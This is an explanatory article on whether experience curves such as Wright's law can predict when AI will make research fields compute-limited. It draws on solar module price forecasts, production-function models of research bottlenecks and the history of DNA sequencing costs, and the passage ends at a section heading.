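# Can experience curves predict when AI will make a research field compute-limited?

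## What experience curves measure and what "compute-limited" means

An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the total quantity made so far. Aircraft engineers used such curves in the 1930s to estimate the labour needed for the next batch of aeroplanes, and energy economists now use them to forecast the price of solar power. The curves are useful because, in many industries, cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

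AI systems now do part of the work of research, and that work has been getting cheaper. If its cost keeps falling along a curve, could a forecaster use the curve to predict when progress in software, mathematics or materials science will depend mainly on computing power ("compute") and no longer on people? It is fairly clear what the curves measure. It is less clear what it would mean for compute to hold back a whole field, and much of the answer depends on that definition.

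### Wright's law

The rule goes back to T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who published it in 1936. Wright had begun studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922, according to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. The graphs, as Mishina describes them in *Learning by New Experiences*, had cost or some part of it on the vertical axis and the aeroplane's place in the production sequence on the horizontal axis. Cost fell steeply at first and then more and more gently. On logarithmic scales the curves became straight lines, which amounts to this formula:

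log(cost) = constant + ω × log(cumulative production)

The slope ω (omega) is negative when cost falls. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) use this notation in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and call the relation Wright's law, partly to avoid committing to any explanation of it.

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by the same factor, 2^ω. The fraction by which cost falls, 1 − 2^ω, is the learning rate. Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.380 for solar modules from 41 years of data. Since 2^−0.380 is about 0.77, the learning rate is about 23%. So if a module costs $100 when the world's factories have made a million, it should cost about $77 at two million, $59 at four million and $45 at eight million. Learning rates differ widely between technologies; the same dataset gives about 44% for transistors and 5% for wind turbines. *Extension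 of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same rule, and the same conversion from slope to learning rate, for magnets and lasers in future fusion plants.

Each doubling of cumulative output takes as much new production as everything that came before it, so a young product gets cheaper quickly and an old one slowly. This pattern helped to turn an engineer's rule of thumb into a general theory of business costs. The Boston Consulting Group's *The Experience Curve* describes a factory that was cutting the costs of monochrome and colour television parts at very different rates, even though it used the same workers and processes for both. A plausible explanation was that the parts were at different positions on a cost curve. Semiconductors, which came in many varieties with different growth rates, then supplied the evidence for the wider concept.

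Most retellings of Wright's rule leave out some details. The rule concerned the average cost of all the aircraft built up to a given point. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of an average that falls by 10% with each doubling of the number of units built, so that if the first 10 units average $100 each, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. J. R. Crawford later applied the rule to the labour in each single unit, using aircraft data from the Second World War. The choice between the two versions matters little after the first few units, because if the average follows the formula, the unit cost falls with the same slope at a lower level. It matters more that Wright's samples were small, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another. It also matters more that, as Colasuonno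 notes, the derivation assumed no major design changes during construction, whereas AI developers replace their product several times a year.

It is harder to explain why cost falls than to show that it does. Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the war. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. A standard fit gives a slope of −0.472, or 27.9% fewer hours per doubling of cumulative output, but Mishina warns against taking that number at face value. Cumulative output and the monthly rate of output rose together, as they do in most such data, so it is hard to separate learning from economies of scale statistically. Wright attributed the fall in cost to more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and more tooling. Adam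 Smith gave almost the same list in the eighteenth century to explain the productivity of a pin factory, which he credited to the division of labour that a large market makes possible.

Novikov (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Three different mechanisms generate learning curves of indistinguishable shape, so nobody can infer from the shape which mechanism produced it. Novikov also compares Wright's curve to AI scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its parameters, training data and training compute. The two have a similar mathematical form, but scaling laws don't include prices.

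If people buy more of a product because it got cheaper, production and cost will be correlated even when nobody learns anything by producing. A forecaster can still use that correlation to extend present trends, but a government or laboratory that plans to lower costs by producing more needs to know that the extra production will lower them. Lafond and colleagues therefore treat Wright's law as a guide to policy only if experience causes the fall in cost.

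### The time trend, and why it usually gives the same answer

A simpler rule leaves production out. It holds that cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ (mu) is the yearly rate of change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat this as a generalised version of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The rule allows for any trend, including none. Farmer and Lafond show that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no clear long-term trend, and that the price of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. Over roughly the same period as nuclear power, a watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper.

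One of these rules depends on what factories do and the other only on the calendar, yet their forecasts for most technologies are nearly the same. Sahal pointed out the reason in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, so that its logarithm rises by r every year. By Wright's law the logarithm of cost then changes by ω × r every year. That is a constant, and a constant yearly change in the logarithm of cost is exactly what the time trend describes. Hence Sahal's identity:

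μ = ω × r

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate r at 0.318, so cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. Multiplying r by −0.380 gives −0.121, which matches their separate estimate of μ from the cost data alone and means that costs fell about 11% a year. For transistors, the product is −0.494 and the direct estimate is −0.498. The match is poorer for wind turbines (−0.025 against −0.038), whose production grew much more erratically.

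Steady growth of this kind is common because cumulative production is a running total, which one bad year barely changes. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth is 0.256 for production but only 0.040 for cumulative production. This steadiness is convenient for forecasters, but it makes it very hard to tell which rule is better. The two rules perform almost equally well in hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only past data and then checked against what happened next.

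Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when growth slows. If r for solar modules dropped from 0.318 to 0.1, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by just under 4% a year, while the time trend would still predict 11%. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) estimate that solar electricity in 2050 could cost about $8 per megawatt-hour on the time trend, and $12 to $15 on Wright's law under plausible scenarios for how much solar the world builds. They argue that growth has to slow at some point, because at present rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. They consider the gap between the two forecasts small compared with the other uncertainties, and they don't conclude which rule is better.

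Anyone who applies a cost curve to AI faces the same choice between modeling cost as a function of experience and as a function of time. The choice makes little difference while AI use grows exponentially, but it matters for forecasts that extend past the end of that growth.

### What it means for a field to be compute-limited

From here on, a field is compute-limited if its output would rise more from a given percentage increase in compute than from the same increase in any other input. For example, a field is compute-limited if 10% more compute would raise its yearly output of sound results by 6%, while 10% more researchers would raise it by 3% and 10% more of any other input would raise it by less than 6%. If the effects of compute and researchers were swapped, the field would be limited by people.

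This is a working definition, not an established measure. It requires some way of counting a field's output, which is difficult because ten minor results may be worth less than one major one. It also compares percentages and leaves out prices. Ten per cent more compute may cost a field far more, or far less, than ten per cent more researchers, so a research funder can't decide what to buy from the definition alone. Finally, it describes a field at one moment, and a field can become compute-limited and later stop being so.

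Research fields can be limited by things other than compute. Some are short of trained people. Others have to wait for experiments. A plant breeder who gets one harvest a year can't get a second by renting more processors. A historian may lack data because the letters that would answer the question were burned. In fields where people make claims faster than competent readers can check them, checking is the bottleneck. And if a field could answer almost any question within a day, the bottleneck would be judgement about which questions are worth answering.

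To see how a shortage of one input holds back output, economists often use a formula with two inputs and a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that describes how easily one input can replace the other. In words: raise each input to a power s, take a weighted average, and undo the power. In symbols:

output = [a × compute^s + (1 − a) × labour^s]^(1/s)

The weight a sets how much compute counts relative to research labour, whether people or AI systems supply that labour. The exponent s sets how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − s). If s is above zero, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If s is below zero, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of either caps output.

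Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the case of equal weights and s = −0.2. Compute, labour and output all start at 1, and then labour increases while compute stays fixed. Because s is negative, the labour term shrinks as labour grows. For example, 1,000 to the power −0.2 is 0.25, and the term approaches zero as labour grows without limit. That leaves only the compute term, 0.5, inside the brackets. Raising 0.5 to the power 1/(−0.2), or −5, gives 32, so no amount of research labour can raise output more than 32-fold while compute stays fixed.

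The approach to that ceiling is slow. The last column of this table gives the approximate gain from 10% more compute, scaled up from the gain for a smaller increase.

| Research labour (compute fixed at 1) | Output | Gain in output from 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 100 | 6.0 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 9% |
| unlimited | 32 | 10% |

This imaginary field meets the working definition of compute-limited as soon as labour exceeds 1, when output has barely risen and is still far below its ceiling. A compute-limited field can therefore still progress quickly. At a thousand times the original labour, output has grown tenfold, and extra labour still helps, though less than extra compute would.

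The ceiling is very sensitive to s. With equal weights, it is 4-fold at s = −0.5 and 1,024-fold at s = −0.1, and there is no ceiling at s = 0. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of s for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and gives several reasons not to apply them to research. Most of the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas abundant AI labour would change it by factors of thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because industries eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, and are weak evidence about the effect of cleverer or faster ones. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions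 of the same formula.

When s is above zero and the weights are equal, a field benefits most from increasing the input it already has more of. Oddly, a field with compute to spare would then count as compute-limited under this definition, and the label would describe what drives the field rather than a shortage of compute.

### Ability, cost parity and compute limitation

Forecasts about AI and research often confuse three events that can happen years apart. One is that an AI system becomes able to do a research task, whatever the price. Another is cost parity, when AI produces a result of a given quality as cheaply as people do. The third is that the whole field becomes compute-limited.

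Of the three, only cost parity has a date that a cost curve can predict. Suppose an AI system can already do a certain analysis to a professional standard, but at eight times what a person would charge. If the cost halves every year, parity is three years away. If it falls only as fast as the price of solar modules has, parity takes about 17 years on the time trend. On Wright's law, it takes close to eight doublings of cumulative production, so the date depends on how quickly those doublings happen. The calculation needs a fixed standard of quality and a human wage for comparison. It also assumes that the system can already do the task. A cost curve can't predict when a system will first succeed, because there is no price to extrapolate before then.

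AI can reach cost parity on a task without making the field compute-limited, because compute limitation depends on the whole research process. For example, a project might need four weeks of calculation and writing, followed by six weeks in a laboratory. If AI did the calculation and writing instantly and for free, the project would still take six weeks. The field would finish projects about 1.7 times as fast, but more compute would not speed it up further. Laboratory work would limit the field, even though AI's cost would be far below parity on every task it can do.

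*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) generalizes this, using AI research as the example. It models a field that must combine a range of tasks, and separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. The two are usually lumped together as "better AI". The tasks left to people limit the field's total research capacity. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.61), AI that can do half of the tasks raises capacity at most about sixfold, however cheap and plentiful the AI becomes. At that limit, 10% more people would raise capacity by 10%, and 10% more compute would leave it unchanged.

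In Tadepalli's formula, cheaper AI labour can turn a compute-limited field into a people-limited one, which makes it hard to infer compute limitation from a price curve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI can do 90% of a field's tasks and the available compute supplies nine times as much research labour as the field's people do. The field is then strongly compute-limited, because 10% more compute raises its research capacity by about 9%. If AI becomes ten times as efficient, with the same machines and the same list of tasks it can do, the gain from 10% more compute drops to about 7%. After another tenfold improvement it is about 3%, against nearly 7% for 10% more people. Research capacity has grown about twentyfold by then, but the field is now people-limited because AI and human labour are complements, so human labour becomes scarce as AI labour gets cheaper.

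Such a field stays compute-limited as prices fall only if AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do before, or if the field needs compute for something besides running AI researchers. Tadepalli's model covers only inference, the running of trained models, and leaves out compute for training and experiments. Where experiments run on computers, as they do in AI research, cheaper inference increases the demand for experiments, and compute for them may become the bottleneck even as the price of an hour of AI reasoning keeps falling. Where experiments need furnaces or test tubes, laboratory capacity limits how many can be run.

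## Solar panels: how well the method forecasts at its best

A predicted date for cost parity can be no more accurate than the cost curve behind it. Much of the reputation of cost curves comes from solar panels. Researchers have tested the curves on solar and dozens of other products by measuring how far off forecasts made from earlier data would have been. For solar modules, a ten-year forecast should fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true price roughly two times in three. That is a wide range, but many energy models did far worse.

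### How a hindcast works

Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts for 51 products, including transistors, beer, polystyrene and solar modules, from every starting year that the data allowed.

Each hindcast begins with six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes in cost and five in cumulative production. The slope of the experience curve, ω, comes from those changes alone:

ω = sum of (X × Y) / sum of X²

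Here X is one year's change in the logarithm of cumulative production, and Y is the same year's change in the logarithm of cost. The method then forecasts the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast starts from the last known cost and moves along the curve by the amount that production actually grew.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logarithm of a product's cost fell by 0.10 a year (about 10%) while the logarithm of its cumulative production rose steadily by 0.30 a year. Then ω is −0.10/0.30, or −0.33, and the learning rate is about 21%. Over the next four years, the logarithm of cumulative production rises by another 1.2, so the method forecasts that the logarithm of cost will fall by 0.4, taking the cost to 67% of its level at the start of those four years. If the cost actually falls only to 75%, the error is the difference between the logarithms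 of the actual and forecast costs, about 0.11.

Whether 0.11 is a large error depends on the product. The yearly change in the cost of geothermal electricity has a standard deviation of 0.022, so an error of 0.11 is five times the usual yearly fluctuation. For hard disk drives the standard deviation is 0.314, so the same error is only about a third of the usual fluctuation. Lafond and colleagues therefore divide each error by the product's own volatility, and they also adjust for errors growing with the length of the forecast. They can then pool the errors from all 51 products and compare their distribution with the one that theory predicts.

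The window then moves forward by a year and the procedure starts again. A 41-year record such as solar's yields 630 forecasts if there is no limit on how far ahead they extend. These forecasts overlap heavily, so their errors contain much less information than 630 independent errors would. To deal with this, Lafond and colleagues simulated many datasets of the same size that followed Wright's law apart from random noise, and ran the same hindcasts on them. The real errors looked like the simulated ones, so the data are compatible with Wright's law, although this doesn't show that the law is right.

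The test also favored Wright's law by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. Someone forecasting in 1995 would have had to guess how many solar panels the world would make by 2005, and a bad guess would have made the cost forecast wrong even if the curve was perfect.

### Why Wright's law barely beat the time trend

Even with that advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend. When one overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law appeared to do better at the longest horizons, but few of the products have long enough records to test forecasts that far ahead, and Lafond and colleagues put little weight on the difference.

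Wright's law and the time trend nearly tie because, by Sahal's identity, they have exactly the same expected error when growth is perfectly steady. Wright's law forecasts better only when growth varies, because a forecaster can then compare fast years with slow ones to estimate how strongly cost responds to experience. Solar's growth varied more than most, with a standard deviation of 0.133 around its average of 0.318. By the error formula for Wright's law, this variation makes the part of the error variance that comes from misjudging the slope about 15% smaller than it would be under steady growth, a modest gain. The leftover yearly noise is also slightly lower for Wright's law, at 0.145 compared with 0.153 for the time trend.

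An earlier, broader comparison had a similar result. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules on 62 technologies. Besides Wright's law and the time trend, these included a rule in which cost depends only on the current year's production, as it would if economies of scale explained everything, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two rules that each combined two explanations. Wright's law forecast best, and the time trend did almost as well. The rule based on current production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that experience helps predict cost in ways that current output alone does not.

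The combined rules were not worth their extra complexity. The one that merged Wright's law with the time trend fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. With only 10 to 39 years of data per technology, the extra parameter mostly fitted noise. Adding research spending, patents or other plausible causes to a cost curve could cause the same problem.

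Nagy and colleagues found that forecasting error varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends less on the choice between Wright's law and the time trend than on how predictable the technology is.

Farmer and Lafond tested only the time trend, on 53 technologies that were getting significantly cheaper, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. After scaling, the errors for transistors, chemicals and solar modules all followed roughly the same distribution, so forecasters can use errors from many products to judge how far to trust a forecast for one. Forecasts also improved with more years of past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tried in their main comparison. If rates of progress often shifted, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse.

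At long horizons, progress in the sample was slightly slower than forecast. For horizons of up to 11 years, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

These three tests are not fully independent, because J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all of them and most of the data come from one database at the Santa Fe Institute. That database holds mainly technologies that someone had already thought worth plotting, so the tests are better evidence about how forecasts perform on technologies with an established downward trend than about whether a new technology will have one.

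### How large the errors should be

The main practical product of this work is a formula for the likely size of a forecast's error. In the simplified version that Lafond and colleagues give, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

variance ≈ σ² × (1 + ρ)² / (1 + ρ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the size of the yearly noise around the curve, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The autocorrelation ρ (rho) measures how strongly the noise carries over from one year to the next. If ρ is positive, a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

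The last bracket contains two kinds of error. The term τ comes from random yearly shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the true slope. The term τ²/m arises because the forecaster has to estimate the slope, and a small mistake in the estimate causes a larger forecast error each year. This term grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the record gets longer.

For solar modules, σ is 0.145 and m is 40. Lafond and colleagues use a ρ of 0.19, an average across products. For a forecast ten years ahead, the last bracket is 10 + 100/40, or 12.5, and the factor containing ρ is about 1.37. The variance is then 0.145² × 1.37 × 12.5, or about 0.36, and the standard deviation is 0.60. Since e^0.60 is about 1.8, an error of one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

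The central forecast extends the experience curve. If the natural logarithm of a module's price keeps falling by 0.121 a year, as it has in the past, the module will cost about 30% of its starting price after ten years. The table shows the forecast for a module that costs $1.00 today, in constant dollars, assuming production keeps growing at its past rate.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Within one standard deviation | 95% range |
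|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.55 | $0.37 to $0.82 | $0.25 to $1.20 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.16 to $0.54 | $0.09 to $0.97 |
| 20 | $0.09 | $0.04 to $0.23 | $0.01 to $0.55 |

The 95% range still includes a price rise after five years, but just excludes one after ten. Beyond that, the expected fall grows faster than the uncertainty, so we can be more confident that the price will fall, even though the exact price becomes harder to predict.

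A long record makes forecasts much less uncertain. If solar had only five yearly changes on record, the last bracket at ten years would be 10 + 100/5, or 30, and one standard deviation would be a factor of about 2.5. That is about as uncertain as a 20-year forecast from the full record. The simplified formula is only rough for records this short, but AI prices have the same problem because their record is only a few years long.

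The least certain number in the formula is ρ. Solar's own record gives −0.019, but Lafond and colleagues did not trust estimates from single products, many of which have fewer than 20 years of data. They used 0.19, the average across products after excluding nine with implausibly extreme values. Some of their attempts to fit ρ to the forecast errors gave about 0.4. Over ten years, solar's own value would give a factor of about 1.65 and 0.4 would give 1.95, so the choice of ρ moderately changes the width of the band but does not change the central forecast.

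### The polysilicon shortage

Solar prices fell unevenly. In the mid-2000s, makers of solar cells ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in most cells. Module prices stopped falling and for a time rose, even though production grew every year. In 2008, a forecaster looking at the last few years of data could reasonably have concluded that the long decline in prices was over.

Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, reported that industry experts expected the price rise to be a short-lived departure from the trend. Their own method used no information about silicon, but it also treated the rise as temporary, because it fitted a line to the whole record and read the forecast off that line. Its forecast for the next year was therefore well below the last observed price. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the last observed price and treat past shocks as permanent. They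 found that this is more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. For solar at the end of the shortage, the fitted line would probably have done better, because prices then fell faster than their long-run average rate.

Farmer and Lafond also attribute much of the width of their solar forecast's error bands to the large deviation during the shortage. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that a module in 2030 would cost at least as much as one did in 2013. A forecaster who treated the shortage as a one-off and removed it from the data would have got a narrower band and been unprepared for the next shortage, in the early 2020s.

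Measured learning rates depend on where the shortage falls in the data. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants*, a cost study of plants that make fuel from sunlight, gives a learning rate for silicon modules of 32% from 2006 to 2020 but 25% over the past 40 years. The shortage had inflated prices in 2006, so a curve that starts that year is steeper. After five more doublings of production, a $1.00 module would cost about $0.15 at the higher rate and $0.24 at the lower one.

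### How agencies and experts did

Governments relied on projections that were more elaborate than simple curves, but these were far too pessimistic about solar. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams whose integrated assessment models combine energy, economics and climate to inform international policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

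Over ten years, the average projected fall of 2.6% a year would leave 77% of the original cost, while the actual fall of 15% a year left about 20%. The average projection for 2020 was nearly four times the actual cost. As a rough comparison, the long-run trend for solar modules, a fall of about 11% a year, would have left 30%, which is 1.5 times the actual cost and within one standard deviation.

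These projections described what would happen under certain policies and were not meant as predictions. But Way and colleagues found the same bias in the scenarios with the most ambitious climate policies and the fastest technical progress. The outlooks of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, also had this bias. Naam (2020) reported in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* that solar power in 2020 cost less than a quarter of what the IEA had forecast in 2010, and less than half of what Naam had forecast in 2011 in one of the most optimistic projections of the time.

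Many of the models contained Wright's law, but the limits that modellers added to it caused problems. In a model that minimises energy costs, cheaper solar leads to more installations, which make solar cheaper still, and modelled installations may grow faster than anyone could achieve in practice. To prevent this, modellers capped solar's growth rate and set a floor below which its cost could not fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and leave them out. A Wright's law forecast published in 2010 without cost floors was far more accurate for 2020 than any of the agency or model projections made at the time.

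In 2015, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected that electricity from large solar plants would cost $91 per megawatt-hour in 2050. By 2024, it had cut that projection by 77%, to $21, according to pv magazine, a trade publication.

Asking experts directly did not solve the problem. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The first came from expert elicitation, in which researchers interview or survey specialists to get a range of likely costs. The second came from four statistical models based on Wright's law or the time trend, using only data from before each forecast. The models' ranges contained the true 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to the true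 cost for five of the six technologies.

But both sources underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the work from one of the research centres involved, reports that the central cost forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a shift in favour of clean technology in policies, markets and public attitudes across the whole energy sector. A curve fitted to data from before such a shift can't predict it.

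This comparison is narrow. It covers one decade and forecasts of at most ten years, and the six technologies are related, so a single favourable shift could have made all the forecasts too high. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. In Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, progress tended to fall slightly short of the trend at long horizons, so it would also be wrong to correct for the bias by assuming that progress always beats the trend.

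### How the newer forecasts have fared

Way and colleagues used Wright's law, with error bands, to forecast the cost of solar electricity up to 2050. They first ran hindcasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The hindcasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and erratic, but their ranges were suitably wide.

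The forecasts depend on how much the world builds. If solar, wind and batteries grow fast enough to replace fossil fuels by around 2050, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. If growth stalls, costs fall less. Way and colleagues don't forecast which scenario will happen. *Impact on solar energy costs of tripling renewables capacity by 2030* (University of Oxford's Smith School, May 2023) uses this kind of reasoning to estimate that tripling capacity would cut solar costs by about 40–50%.

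It is too early to judge a forecast for 2050. Module prices are only an indirect check on the cost of electricity, but so far they have fallen faster than the trend. In the summer of 2023 a module cost about $0.22 per watt. An opinion piece in pv magazine, *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023), extended the trend to forecast a price of $0.097 in 2030, by which time installed capacity would have grown 11-fold. That implies a learning rate of about 21%, close to the historical one. But pv magazine India's *China module market watches 2026 export rebate signals* (2025) reported a benchmark price of $0.088 for Chinese export modules in December 2025, already below the forecast for 2030.

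Much of that fall came from a price war. The world's factories could make more than twice as many modules in 2024 as people installed, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (Shaw, 2026) describes prices of $0.07 to $0.09 per watt in 2024 and 2025 as below cost, so part of the apparent progress came from losses that manufacturers couldn't sustain forever. When China announced that it would end an export tax rebate, the benchmark rose to $0.115 by 20 January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). That rise took about a month and, in logarithms, was nearly twice the usual yearly noise. Analysts cited by pv magazine that January expected about $0.12 in the second half of the year.

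Farmer and Lafond's older forecast can be checked over a longer period. It starts at $0.82 per watt in 2013 and falls by about 10% a year, reaching roughly $0.25 in 2025, in 2013 dollars. Their error formula gives a 95% range of about $0.05 to $1.20. Both the price-war low and the rebound fall inside it, near the bottom. This is a limited success, because the range also included a price rise of nearly 50% from the 2013 level.

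Forecasts from cost curves have thus been better than the alternatives for solar, but have still been off by factors of two or three. Their errors since 2010 have mostly been in the same direction. *Clean technology cost projections*, a dataset of published estimates, notes that many projections for solar and batteries remain too pessimistic.

### What made solar easy

Solar modules suit this method unusually well. They are a standard product that factories make in enormous numbers, and a watt of capacity in full sunlight has meant the same thing since the 1950s, so a buyer can compare a module from 1980 directly with one from 2025. Farmer and Lafond contrast this kind of measure with the price of a television set. Televisions have steadily improved, so a price curve for them understates progress unless someone corrects for quality, which takes judgement.

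Solar also has four decades of yearly data, during which production grew fast enough to give many doublings of experience. Without such a record, a forecaster has to get a learning rate elsewhere. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one way to do this for geothermal power, which has little deployment data. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, which they judge more reliably than future costs. The forecaster then takes a range of learning rates from older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

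Forecasters also find it harder to decide what counts as experience with a new technology. They could give each type of electrolyser its own curve or use one curve for all types, and they face the same choice for countries and components. *The structure of technological learning* works through these choices for electrolysers and shows that several defensible versions give materially different projected costs, even with the same learning rate. For solar modules, a single global curve has worked well enough that forecasters seldom have to make these choices.

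Even so, modules are only part of the cost of a solar plant. The owner also pays for mounting frames, wiring, land and labour, and Farmer and Lafond observe that these other costs have not fallen as fast. As modules get cheaper, they make up a smaller share of the total cost, so each halving of their price saves less than the one before.

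## DNA sequencing: a price collapse that moved the bottleneck

DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical letters (bases) in a piece of DNA, is a closer precedent for AI than solar power because it is an input to research. It has also become cheaper much faster and much less steadily than solar modules, whose price has fallen at a fairly steady rate for four decades. Sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022.

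Both figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funded large sequencing centres and collected their costs several times a year. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand (2026) print the full series in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. It divides into four periods:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
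| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 12% |

Until late 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project. They then switched to "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments in one run, and the cost fell 21-fold in a year. The gap between the last two rows is a smaller break, from $4,211 in April 2015 to $1,363 in July, when the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) explains that the system's chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. Since then the cost has fallen at about the same rate as the price of solar modules.

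NHGRI's series stops in May 2022. *Sequencing Costs*, a personal web page for people planning experiments, listed $3 per billion bases as an achievable price in August 2025. That is about $270 for a human genome, excluding sample preparation. NHGRI's figure would have reached about $340 by then if it had kept falling by 12% a year, but it also covers staff, equipment and overheads, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will produce a single successor to NHGRI's curve, because competing machines now produce different kinds of data at different prices.

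### What the number measures

For most of the period, NHGRI calculated the "cost per genome" rather than recording what anyone spent to sequence a human genome. The centres reported their cost per million bases for whatever they were sequencing, which in the early years included chickens, honeybees and sea urchins. NHGRI multiplied that cost by 3,000, because a human genome has three billion bases, and then by the number of times a machine has to read each base to give a usable result. It set this number at 6 for Sanger sequencing and 30 for most second-generation machines, whose shorter reads are harder to piece together.

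The size of the drop at the break therefore depends heavily on the unit. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per million bases fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the cost per genome fell only about fivefold. Real projects could also cost more than the curve implies. The calculated cost of a human-sized genome was $13.8 million in October 2005, while the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, had cost about $30 million over the life of the project.

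The later genomes are also a different product, because researchers assemble them by aligning fragments to the reference genome that earlier projects paid for. A high-quality genome assembled from longer reads without a reference cost around $20,000 when Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand wrote, down from about $1 million five years earlier.

### How far a fitted trend would have missed

Calculating the time trend requires only two prices, because the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost depends only on the first and last observations. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted by extending the trend from three of the periods.

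| Trend fitted to | Date forecast | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | October 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,743 | about 170 times too high |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | October 2015 | $8 | $1,245 | about 150 times too low |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | May 2022 | $1,230 | $525 | 2.3 times too high |

Only the third error is about the size that solar forecasts would lead one to expect. Error bars would not have helped with the first two. From 2001 to 2007 the yearly changes in log cost were fairly regular, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Putting that into the simplified error formula used for solar modules gives a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.7 for a four-year forecast. The actual error was about nine standard deviations, and no reasonable correction for the short record would close that gap. Error bars based on years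 in which every centre used the same method contain no information about how a new method would change the cost.

A forecaster who includes the break in the data gets a range too wide to plan with. Farmer and Lafond used 13 years of sequencing costs in their test of the time trend. The average yearly change in the logarithm of cost was −0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.83, and both figures were the most extreme among the 66 technologies they considered. With those numbers, one standard deviation for a ten-year forecast is a factor of more than 60 in either direction.

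### Why sequencing does not support Wright's law

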